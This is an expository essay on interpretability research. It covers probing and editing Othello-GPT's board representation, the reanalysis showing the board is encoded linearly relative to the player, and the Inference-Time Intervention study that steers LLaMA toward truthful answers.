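Kenneth Li of Harvard and five colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, released their study of Othello-GPT in October 2022. It addressed a dispute over how language models, which are trained only to predict the next word, can write basic code and solve logic puzzles. Some researchers had argued, on philosophical or mathematical grounds, that a network trained this way can learn only "surface statistics", which Li and colleagues describe as a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process that generates the text. The alternative is that the network builds a model of that process. The distinction matters in practice because a correlation that holds in the training data may fail on unfamiliar input.

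In *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023), Kenneth Li explained the problem with a parable he credits to Wattenberg. Two friends play Othello near an open window and call out each move. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, begins to call out legal moves of its own. Later the friends find birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in a grid that matches their current game. One of them rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow then announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. This response is the evidence that the crow relies on the seeds, because the grid alone could have been a by-product of its listening.

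There was already some evidence that language models represent simple things such as colours, directions and true-or-false states. Li and colleagues wanted a more complicated world whose state they could still know exactly.

### Chess without a board

They took the idea of using a board game from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), which trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 chess games. The training data recorded each move as a pair of squares, so "f1, b5" meant that the piece on f1 moved to b5. This notation let Toshniwal's team test the model without a probe. They gave it the moves of a game, added "f1", and checked which square it predicted next. If a bishop stood on f1, predicting a square that no bishop could reach showed that the model had failed to track the bishop, and predicting a square occupied by a pawn of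 the same colour showed that it had failed to track the pawn.

To test whether the model tracked where pieces were, the team inserted the letter for the piece type before 15% of the moves in training. They could then end a test prompt with "N", for knight, and see which square the model predicted. On 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game, the model always predicted a correct square for the piece type the player moved next, and did so 99.6% of the time for other types. A model trained without the letters predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece the player actually moved and 91.9% of the time for other pieces. With only 15,000 training games, its accuracy for the piece actually moved fell to 74.0%.

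These answers are strong behavioural evidence that the model kept track of the board, but Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine how it did so. Their model was also worse at finding every legal move. When a piece had several legal destinations, the team took that many of the model's top predictions, and on average 85.6% of them were legal. They expected this because the model had learned from the games of strong players, who make only sensible moves. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 20 million random games.

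### How discs change colour

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. According to the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping an unbroken line of opposing discs, in any direction, between the new disc and another of the same colour. All the trapped discs change colour. A player who cannot outflank anything misses a turn, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

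Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Their games start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black plays E3. The white disc on E4 now lies between E3 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it white. The board then looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | white | white | white |
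| **E** | black | black | black |

Black can now play any of the five tiles from C2 to C6. C4, for example, would trap D4 against E4.

The list of moves for this position is just "E3, D3". It doesn't mention E4 or D4, though both discs have changed colour.

### Training Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. The other four tiles are full from the start. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and each activation vector contains 512 numbers. The weights start at random. After each move, the network assigns a probability to each token. Training raises the probability of the move that actually came next and never rewards the network for winning.

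Li and colleagues trained one network on games from Othello championships and another on synthetic games. The championship collection held about 140,000 games, of which they used 80% for training. The synthetic games consisted of legal moves chosen without any strategy. Li and colleagues describe them as a uniform sample of all possible finished games, which are the leaves of the game tree. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a study of the same network, instead describes a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn. The two procedures differ because sampling finished games uniformly would favour moves that leave more ways to continue. The second is more plausible, since the tree is too large for anyone to list all its leaves.

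The team then tested each network on games it had not seen, checking at every step whether its most probable next move was legal. The network trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* originally attributed the championship network's higher error rate to having to learn strategy as well as legality. That network also had less than a hundredth as many training games, and the post's writer later decided that this was more likely to be the main reason.

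To test whether the network had memorized the games, Li and colleagues made a new set of 20 million games, none of which began with C5. Black has four possible opening moves (C5, D6, E3 and F4), so this removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02%. Some boards that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, and it had not been trained on a sequence that began with C5.

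This is convincing evidence that the network didn't memorize whole games. But it could still have relied on subtler statistics, such as rules of thumb about which moves become legal after which others. To find out what the network had learned, the team had to look at its activations.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each tile to classify it as empty, black or white from a single activation. They tried linear probes and two-layer probes at every layer. The table gives the lowest error rate for each network, with the layer in brackets.

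| Network | Linear probe (%) | Two-layer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 (layer 1) | 25.4 (layer 2) |
| Championship games | 23.6 (layers 4 and 5) | 9.4 (layer 4) |
| Synthetic games | 20.4 (layer 3) | 1.7 (layer 7) |

At layer 7, the two-layer probe's error was 1.7% on the synthetic network and 26.2% on the random one. These differences are not due to chance. The team repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 percentage points.

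The obvious baseline is a probe that always answers "empty", but the published figures for it are confusing. The main text gives 52.95% without saying clearly whether this is accuracy or error, and a footnote gives an error rate of 47%, which would make 52.95% the accuracy. Counting the tiles suggests instead that 52.95% is the error rate. Between the first move and the 59th, the number of empty tiles falls from 59 to 1, so the average is 30 out of 64, or 47%. If the test positions are spread evenly over full-length games, a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time.

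The same count provides a more useful baseline. Li and colleagues point out that a linear function of the move list can determine which tiles are occupied. A probe that identified the occupied tiles perfectly but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on half of those tiles, or 26.5% of all tiles. That is close to the results for the random network, so its activations seem to preserve roughly which tiles have discs and almost nothing about their colours. If all the probes' errors on the synthetic network are about colour, the linear probe gets roughly 38% of the discs wrong and the two-layer probe about 3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

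Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations* revised this conclusion by labelling the discs differently.

The two-layer probe might have worked out the board itself instead of finding it in the network's activations. The comparison with the random network is good but incomplete evidence against this. On the random network's activations, the same probe barely improved on the linear one, so training the network must have made the colours easier to extract. The trained network may still store a clear record of recent captures and leave the last step of the calculation to the probe. An intervention can test whether the network uses the information the probe extracts, even if the probe does part of the calculation.

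### Editing the board

Suppose a researcher gives Othello-GPT the moves "E3, D3" and wants it to continue as if D4 were black. She lets the network run as far as layer 4 and takes the activation $x$ for the last move. The probe reads D4 as white, so its answer has a large error when she compares it with the edited board $B'$. She then changes the activation to reduce that error:

$$x' \leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(p_\theta(x),B'\big)}{\partial x}.$$

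Here $p_\theta$ is the probe, $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is its cross-entropy error, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update uses gradient descent, as in training the probe, but it changes the activation and keeps the probe's weights $\theta$ fixed. With the noun-verb probe from the first section and a step size of 0.1, one step moves the activation $(2,1)$ to about $(1.82,1.18)$ and raises the probability of "verb" from 0.12 to 0.22. After four steps, that probability is above 0.5. In Othello-GPT, the researcher repeats the step until the probe classifies D4 as black, then runs the next layer.

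If the network uses this representation, its predicted legal moves should no longer include C4, because D4 is no longer a white disc to capture. They should now include D2 and D6, because Black could trap D3 or D5 against D4. The other four moves should stay legal.

An edit at one layer is unlikely to be enough. The network has a separate activation for every move in the game, and the researcher has changed only the last one. The activations for earlier moves still carry information about the original game, so they can restore the old board when attention in layer 5 combines them with the edited one. The researcher therefore has to edit the last activation again after layer 5 and after every later layer. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe showed the old colour again. When they repeated the edit at later layers, the new colour persisted.

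They got the best results by starting at layer 4 and so editing five layers, although an appendix gives layer 5 as the best starting point. They suggest that starting earlier interferes with layers where the board representation is not yet reliable, while starting later leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

All 64 tiles share one activation, so an edit to D4 might disturb other discs. The team tried to prevent this by adding a penalty for changes in the probe's reading of the other tiles:

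$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{edited tile}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other tiles}}.$$

Without the penalty ($\beta=0$) and starting from layer 5, the network made an average of 0.22 errors per position. With nine other values of $\beta$, the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.77, so the penalty didn't clearly help.

### Boards that no game can reach

The main test used 1,000 edited boards that could occur in a legal game and 1,000 that could not. If an edited board had $N$ legal moves, the team took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

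| Edited boards | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

By this definition, every illegal move in the top $N$ takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable boards produced any mistake. For the unreachable boards, the maximum is 30.

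No legal sequence of moves produces the board in the D4 example. The only legal way to have discs on those six tiles is to play E3 and D3, and D3 always turns D4 white. A network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which sequences would have no sequence to associate with such a board. Yet Othello-GPT's predictions matched the rules at least as well on unreachable boards as on reachable ones. This is the study's best evidence that later layers compute legal moves from something like a board.

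Following a gradient can also produce a change that fools a classifier without altering anything meaningful, as in the adversarial images that make a network misclassify a photograph, so the probe's new reading would prove little by itself. But Othello-GPT also switched to moves that are legal on the edited board, which would not be expected if the edits had only fooled the probe.

### Could the probe be reading the legal moves?

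*Large language models learn to represent the world* raises an objection that its writer could not refute. In most positions, a person who knows which moves are legal can work out much of the board. Any network that predicts legal moves must contain information about them, so perhaps the probe reconstructs the board from that information. The intervention would then directly change the network's information about which moves are legal, so its new predictions would be unsurprising.

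Several published results count against the idea that the probe was reading the legal moves. Information about legal moves should be easiest to read after layer 8, because a single linear step turns the activation there into the network's predictions. But the two-layer probe's error rate was 4.6% there, compared with 1.7% at layer 7. Li and colleagues also varied the layer at which their edits started. They report that edits to the deepest layers alone could change the probe's reading of the board, but that the network then had too little computation left to adapt its predictions. If the probe had been reading the legal moves, those edits should have changed the predictions most directly.

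Positions near the end of the game also give evidence against the objection. When ten tiles are empty, there are at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets of legal moves, but each of the other 54 tiles may hold a black or a white disc. Positions with ten or fewer empty tiles make up about a sixth of a full game. Even if all the probe's errors at layer 7 fell in those positions, it would still classify about 90% of the tiles there correctly. The colours of neighbouring discs are correlated, so this isn't a proof, but a set of legal moves seems to contain too little information to explain such accuracy.

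The post suggests testing whether the probe does better in positions where the legal moves nearly determine the board. That would be a more direct test, but the post acknowledges that the effect would be hard to separate from a general tendency for the network to do better early in the game.

### Latent saliency maps

Once the researchers could edit one disc at a time, they could test which discs a particular prediction depended on. They showed the results on a picture of the board, which they called a latent saliency map. The network never receives a board, only a list of moves, so an ordinary saliency map, which covers the input, would be hard to interpret.

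To make a map for a move $m$, the researcher runs the network normally and records the probability $p_0(m)$. Then she edits the internal state of one tile $s$, runs the rest of the network, and records the new probability $p_s(m)$. The saliency of the tile is

$$S_s=p_0(m)-p_s(m).$$

She does this separately for each disc and colours its tile by the result. In the published maps, a tile is red if its current state makes the move more likely. Li and colleagues subtract the board's average from every value before drawing the map.

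After "E3, D3", a perfect network that divides its probability equally among the five legal moves would give C4 a probability of 0.2. If the researcher flips D4, C4 becomes illegal and its probability falls to zero, so D4's saliency is 0.2. E4 has the same saliency, because Black needs a disc there to trap the one on D4. If she flips D3, Black still has five legal moves, including C4, so D3's saliency is zero. The saliency map would therefore highlight D4 and E4, the two discs that make C4 legal.

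The maps for the synthetic network looked much like this, with high values on the discs that made the predicted move legal and lower values almost everywhere else. In the championship network's maps, those discs usually had high values too, but so did many others. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since an expert's choice of move depends on the whole board. That is reasonable, but the championship probe's lowest error rate was more than five times as high as the synthetic probe's, so some of the scattered red tiles may come from less accurate edits.

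The maps can also leave out discs that a player would count as part of the explanation. Suppose a move captures two white discs in a row. If the researcher turns the farther one black, that disc can trap the nearer one by itself, so the move stays legal and the farther disc appears unimportant. The same thing happens when a move captures discs along two lines. In the example position, C5 would trap D5 against E5 and also D4 against E3. Flipping either white disc leaves the other capture intact, so neither gets a high value, although flipping both would make C5 illegal. Li and colleagues note these limits and leave combining several edits to future work.

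"Emergent World Representations" describes latent saliency maps as a generalization of TCAV. A latent saliency map replaces TCAV's derivative with a full edit, which may follow a curved path through a nonlinear probe. It then measures the output after the later layers have run. Each map also covers one prediction in one game instead of a whole class.

The team thought that an experienced Othello player could guess from the maps that the goal of the network trained on synthetic games was to make legal moves. In The Gradient, Kenneth Li added that someone who didn't know the game might work out its rule. Both claims are plausible, but the study did not test them on people.

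### Pictures of the probes

Li and colleagues also used PCA to plot the probes' weights. A linear probe has a vector of weights for each tile. For a two-layer probe, they used the weights of the second layer, which is a linear classifier applied to the first layer's output. They plotted one point per tile and joined neighbouring tiles with lines. The resulting picture of the board's grid was jumbled for the random network and clearer for the trained networks, where Kenneth Li compared its shape to "draped cloth on a ball".

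The random network's plot is an important control because some of the grid appears in it without any training. Li and colleagues think the rest may reflect correlations between neighbouring tiles, which is plausible because adjacent discs often change colour together. If so, the picture would show a regularity in Othello games that the probes had picked up, and would be little evidence of how the network uses the board.

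The essay in The Gradient describes the 64 probes as independent, which raises a question about the two-layer plots. If each probe had its own first layer, its hidden units would be in an arbitrary order, and the second-layer weights for two tiles would not be comparable. These plots make sense only if the probes shared a first layer. The linear plots do not have this problem.

Li and colleagues adapted plots from the AlphaZero study to show how many hidden units a probe needs to read the board at each layer. Accuracy increased with the number of hidden units. They also write that accuracy peaks in the middle layers, as it often does for grammatical properties in language models. This fits the championship network, whose best layer was the fourth, better than the synthetic network, whose best was the seventh.

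In a further version, Li and colleagues grouped the tiles by how many moves had passed since each last changed. Probes of moderate size did best on tiles that had gone unchanged for some time, but not for very long. They concluded that the network takes a while to register a change and later starts to lose it. The evidence for the loss is weaker, because a tile can go unchanged for very long only late in a game, and the probe might simply do worse at that stage.

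### What came from probing and what from visualization

The PCA plots, layer-by-layer displays and saliency maps are the study's visualization work. Li and colleagues thank two Harvard groups, the Visual Computing Group and Viégas and Wattenberg's Insight + Interaction Lab, for early discussions. The probes and the comparison with a random network came from research on probing. The reason for intervening did too, since Li and colleagues cite Belinkov's recommendation to test whether a model uses what a probe finds.

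Language researchers had also used probes to edit activations. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) worked with a recurrent network that often chose the wrong verb form when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. They trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. Then they paused the network just after the subject, used the gradient of the probe's error to move the activations slightly toward the correct answer, and let the network continue. The edit raised the share of sentences in which the network preferred the correct verb form from 78.1% to 85.4%. For nonsense sentences with normal grammar, the share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%.

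Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, came even closer to the Othello method. They gave BERT ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [blank] falling", where the blank could be "was" or "were" depending on the sentence's structure. Using Hewitt and Manning's structural probes and two- and three-layer versions of them, they changed BERT's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched one structure or the other. BERT's choice of word changed in a way that suggested it used syntax. A version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions did not appear to use syntax, even though probes could recover it from the activations very well.

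Li and colleagues relate their technique to methods for controlling generated text, which adjust a model's output while its weights stay fixed. Their contribution was to repeat the edit through successive layers and to apply it in a world with exact rules. The earlier studies could check only whether the network shifted from one kind of word to another, but a single edit to the Othello board determines a complete set of legal moves to compare with the model's output. The study did not explain how attention and the MLPs compute the board from the moves, which is the kind of explanation mechanistic interpretability researchers look for.

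In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested in BERT whether such edits change only what the researcher intends. They edited activations with one set of probes and checked the results with another set, trained on different data. They called an edit complete if the second set detected the new value of the property, and selective if its readings of other properties stayed the same. Every method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Edits through nonlinear probes, including the gradient method, worked better than linear edits in the early and middle layers, but worse in the later layers.

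Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to edit the network's activations at layers up to and including the last. Canby and colleagues' results with BERT would favour linear edits at the last layer, although BERT may be a poor guide to a network trained on Othello. The legal moves can partly show whether an edit changed only the intended disc, because accidentally flipping another disc would often change which moves were legal. An accidental flip that left the legal moves unchanged would not be counted as an error.

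## 2023: The board becomes linear when colours are relative to the player

Neel Nanda's background was in mechanistic interpretability. He had worked on circuits in transformers with Chris Olah at the AI company Anthropic before becoming an independent researcher, according to the podcast AXRP (2023). In early 2023 he spent about 20 hours reanalysing Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games.

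He doubted their conclusion that Othello-GPT represented the colours of the discs nonlinearly. Many researchers in his field expect a network to represent each feature as a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, a linear probe should find any feature the network has finished computing, and moving an activation along the right direction should edit that feature. Linear probes had failed to find the colours, yet edits made through two-layer probes had worked.

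Nanda saw two explanations. The network might store colours in a form that no single direction captures, or it might store simpler features linearly, which the two-layer probe then combined. He leaned toward the second but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first. If the first were true, networks would be much harder to reverse-engineer. He later heard that Olah and Wattenberg had debated the same question. As he understood it, Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg thought it really was nonlinear.

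### From one neuron to the whole board

Nanda started with activation patching rather than a probe. This method copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another and measures how much the output moves toward that of the first run. He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a copy that differed only in the last move, which turned C1 from a legal move into an illegal one. Patching a single neuron, one of the values computed inside an MLP, restored 75% of the difference in the network's score for C1.

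To find out what this neuron responded to, he looked at the 1% of positions in a small sample where it was most active. In some of them D2 was white and E3 was black, and in others the colours were reversed. The pattern became clean when he swapped the colours on every other move. The neuron was active when D2 held an opponent's disc and E3 held one of the current player's own, which lets that player capture D2 by playing C1. (Nanda numbers the columns from 0, so his labels for these tiles are C0, D1 and E2.)

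Interpreting a neuron from its top examples had misled researchers studying BERT, but Nanda also had the patching result as separate evidence. His guess led to a test. If the network tracks "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe for colour should work on Black's turns alone, when "mine" always means black. He trained one probe on Black's turns and another on White's, leaving out the first and last few moves of each game. Both probes were nearly perfect, and each was almost the exact negative of the other.

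Nanda then edited the model's representation of the board by reversing an activation's coordinate along the "mine" versus "theirs" direction for one tile. In the first few positions he tried, the predicted moves changed roughly as the rules required. Some edits needed a different strength or layer, and newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than the others. He considered these case studies the weakest part of his work.

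### Why a linear probe missed the colours

Let $s$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). Let $p$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product $sp$:

| Disc | Player to move | $s$ | $p$ | $sp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
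| black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| white | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| white | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a linear probe computes $as+bp+k$ and answers "black" when the result is positive. It would have to be positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. But adding the first two rows gives

$$(a+b+k)+(-a-b+k)=2k>0,$$

while adding the last two gives

$$(a-b+k)+(-a+b+k)=2k<0.$$

No value of $k$ satisfies both. If the four cases are equally common, training leaves all three weights at zero and the probe gives each colour a probability of 0.5. A linear probe for $s$ can succeed by setting $a=1$ and ignoring $p$.

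A two-layer probe can calculate the product. With $g$ again replacing negative numbers with zero,

$$sp=\tfrac12\big[g(s+p)+g(-s-p)-g(s-p)-g(p-s)\big].$$

The two-layer probe in the first section used these same four sums to separate its labels. The network has information about $p$ because its activations reflect each move's place in the sequence, and the players normally alternate. Li and colleagues' two-layer probe should therefore succeed, as it did, if the network stored $s$ and $p$ linearly and the probe multiplied them.

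Their linear probe did somewhat better than guessing colours at random, perhaps because the four cases are not equally common in real games. The player who has just moved has just captured discs, so more of the discs on the board are likely to be that player's. A linear probe can gain a little accuracy by predicting that player's colour more often.

The relative encoding makes sense for the network's task, since a move is legal for either player if it traps a line of "theirs" against one of "mine". With absolute colours, the network would need one version of this rule for Black and another for White. Oddly, though, captured discs are the only ones already on the board that keep their labels when the turn passes. After "E3, D3", for example, Black is to move and the white disc on D4 is "theirs". If Black captures it by playing C4, the disc turns black, but it is still "theirs" because White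 is now to move. The disc on E4 stays black and changes from "mine" to "theirs".

### The systematic test

Nanda, Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan, and Wattenberg tested the idea on a larger scale in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled every tile "mine", "theirs" or "empty" and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations. The table shows the percentage of tiles each kind of probe classified correctly in games not used for training. The row labels are from the paper.

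| Activation | Linear probe, black or white | Two-layer probe, black or white | Linear probe, mine or theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The best relative probe classified 99.6% of tiles correctly, making about one mistake in every four boards. It outperformed the two-layer probes for absolute colour even though it was simpler. Always choosing a tile's most common state at that stage of the game would be right only 61.8% of the time.

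The figures in the first row seem to come from different points in the model. Before the first attention step, a probe could tell empty tiles from full ones with only 76.8% accuracy, so the relative probe's 90.9% must come from a later point. After that step, the accuracy was 98.9%. Combining that accuracy with guesses about colour would give a score of about 73%, so the absolute probe's 62.2% seems to come from an earlier point. The relative probe would still score higher in every row if the absolute probes' figures were moved by one row.

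The baseline from an untrained network is a bigger problem. The paper reports its accuracy as 34% to 37%, but answering "empty" every time would be right about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues' linear probe had reached about 73% on an untrained network, using absolute colours. Without a sound untrained baseline for the relative labels, the probe scores alone do not show how much of the 99.6% is due to training, so the argument depends more on the interventions.

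For those, the team used the probe's weights as directions. To change a tile, they added the vector for its new label to the activation $x$ at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x+\alpha v_d, \qquad d\in\{\text{mine},\ \text{theirs},\ \text{empty}\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They tested 1,000 positions and counted errors the same way Li and colleagues had. They also tried a new edit that erased a disc and left its tile empty.

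| Edit | Errors without intervention | Gradient method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Adding a vector worked at least as well as the gradient method, and it gives stronger evidence of how the network represents the board. Gradient descent optimizes a separate change for each position to produce the desired probe output, and it might find one that has little to do with the board. A fixed vector isn't tuned to each position, so if the same vector for "D4 is mine" produces the right legal moves in many different games, the network very probably uses that direction to represent D4.

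With the simpler method, the team still had to edit several layers. When they edited too few, the model's predictions did not change to match the edit. The team suggests that information from earlier layers may remain after the edit, or that later layers may partly undo it.

### How the network computes the board

A linear representation makes the network easier to reverse engineer because an activation is the sum of what the earlier parts of the network added. Researchers can project each part's contribution onto a direction, such as the one for "A4 is empty", and see which parts moved the activation along it.

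Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did this first for empty tiles. A tile stops being empty when someone plays there and never becomes empty again, so which tiles are empty depends only on which moves appear in the list. The team calculated from the weights alone what the first layer's attention heads would pass on about each move. On average, this output had a cosine similarity of −0.862 with the "empty" direction for the same tile, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. The heads therefore pass on the information that a tile has been played, which accounts for the jump from 76.8% to 98.9% at that step.

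Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. Each of these heads switches between the odd and the even moves as the turn passes. This is separate evidence for the relative encoding, since there would be no obvious reason for the heads to switch if the network tracked black and white.

The team also found directions that represent whether the latest move flipped a disc, and a linear probe for this reached an F1 score of 97.1. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour, to make the network treat it as uncaptured, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network evidently uses this information, though the edit was less precise than changing the disc's owner directly.

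Othello-GPT cannot update the board and flip the captured discs after every move of a whole game, as a programmer would, because it has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. It has to work out the board at every position in parallel. A disc has the colour of whoever last placed or captured it, so the "flipped" directions would be useful as a record of flips at earlier moves, but the paper does not explain how the network gets that record without already knowing the earlier boards.

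The network may not always compute the full board before it finds legal moves. The team compared the earliest layer at which the probe classified all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's top predictions, read out at that layer, were all legal. In the first half of the game, the board usually came first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common toward the end. The reversal still appeared when the team required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make the legal moves possible.

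Late in a game, few tiles are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board still worked after move 30, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without intervention. The team suggests that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and refines it using the board.

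In the first half of the game, the full board can be read before the legal moves can, so it is hard to maintain the objection that the probe reconstructs the board from the legal moves. The order in endgames does not help answer this objection.

### What changed and what each side contributed

Li and colleagues' abstract had described an "emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state", but the representation turned out to be linear. Their measurements were sound, but they had trained their probes to classify discs as black or white, while the network encoded colours relative to the player. Their two-layer probe made up for that difference. The linear result strengthened their main claim, because a simpler probe recovered the board more accurately and a simpler edit changed the predicted moves as the rules required.

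Whether a representation counts as linear also depends on which feature the researcher has in mind. Wattenberg gave the example of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network contained a neuron equal to the squared distance, one researcher might call it a nonlinear representation of distance, and another might call it a linear representation of the quantity that matters for gravity. The trees in BERT had raised the same issue, since they fit squared distances rather than plain ones. For Othello-GPT the choice is less arbitrary, because the relative labels make the board state simpler to read and edit.

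The reanalysis drew on both research traditions. Li and colleagues supplied the network, the probing set-up, the idea of editing the board and the test that scored the edits, and had released their model and code. Nanda expected features to be linear and was used to tracing effects to individual components. Lee ran all the experiments in the joint paper and discovered the "flipped" directions and the endgame results. Visualization also helped. Nanda spent about four of his 20 hours making plots, including heatmaps of the network's scores on a board, though he thought he could have managed with less.

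Nanda was cautious about what the result meant for language models. He estimated that the board took up 128 of the activation's 512 dimensions. A network with only one task can spare that many, but a language model has many tasks and may often get by with shortcuts that use fewer dimensions.

### Steering a language model toward true answers

Meanwhile, four members of the original Othello team had begun to edit the activations of language models. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models give more truthful answers without retraining them. In a forum post with the same title, Kenneth Li cited Othello-GPT as part of the evidence that language models build world models.

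They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, designed to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers. They ran 5,918 question-answer pairs through LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and stored the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

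The team reports that the model's own answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate than a probe's. The two figures measure different tasks, however. A probe that judges a ready-made answer will often be right by luck, since always choosing "false" would succeed about 56% of the time, but a model that has to write an answer has no such advantage.

Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) selects the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs whenever the model generates a token:

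$$a_l^h \leftarrow a_l^h+\alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h.$$

$a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, before the layer adds it to the full activation. The vector $\theta_l^h$ is the truthful direction for that head, or zero if the head was not selected. The shift is $\alpha$ times $\sigma_l^h$, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction. Because the shift never changes, a developer can build it into the model's stored weights, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs. The team chose $K=48$ and $\alpha=15$ after trying many combinations.

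The probes were useful for selecting heads, but their weights did not give the best direction for shifting activations. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without intervention, where the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Shifting along the probes' weights raised the score to 34.8%, while shifting along the difference between the average true and average false activation raised it to 42.3%. The Embedding Projector had used the same calculation for its custom axes. Random directions gave only 31.2%, even with a shift of 20 standard deviations, so the gain did not come from simply disturbing the model. Evidently, the direction that best separates two groups is not always the best one to shift along, as Pahde and colleagues had argued about concept vectors.

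| Model and method | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on the questions | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| LLaMA-7B with ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B with examples and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 |

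Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For the LLaMA-7B rows, training used only 5% of the questions, to match what fits in a prompt, while for the Alpaca and Vicuna rows it used about half. These results come from small 2023 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparisons among them are still informative. On LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt worked better than ITI, and adding ITI to the examples gained only about two points.

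The side effects were worst for Vicuna. Judging by its scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Its average error in predicting ordinary web text (cross-entropy) rose from 2.63 to 3.36, so it gave the correct next token roughly half as much probability as before. As the team strengthened the shift, LLaMA-7B answered "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but is unhelpful.

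Language models graded the answers, and some of the improvements are doubtful. When asked what happens if you step on the cracks in the pavement, LLaMA-7B first replied that you will break your mother's back. With ITI it said "you may break your leg", which the paper lists among the answers that became true. But the team also found modest gains on three other question sets without adjusting the method for them, including a rise from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries, so the method was not simply fitted to TruthfulQA.

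The experiment does not fully support Li and colleagues' suggestion that training gives a language model "a world model of real-world truths". In Othello, the rules determine exactly which moves are legal after an edit to one disc. Here the team shifted many attention heads in a general direction and measured an average score, which might also improve if the direction represented caution or avoiding popular sayings. They do not claim to understand what the shift does inside the model.

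### Later tests of steering

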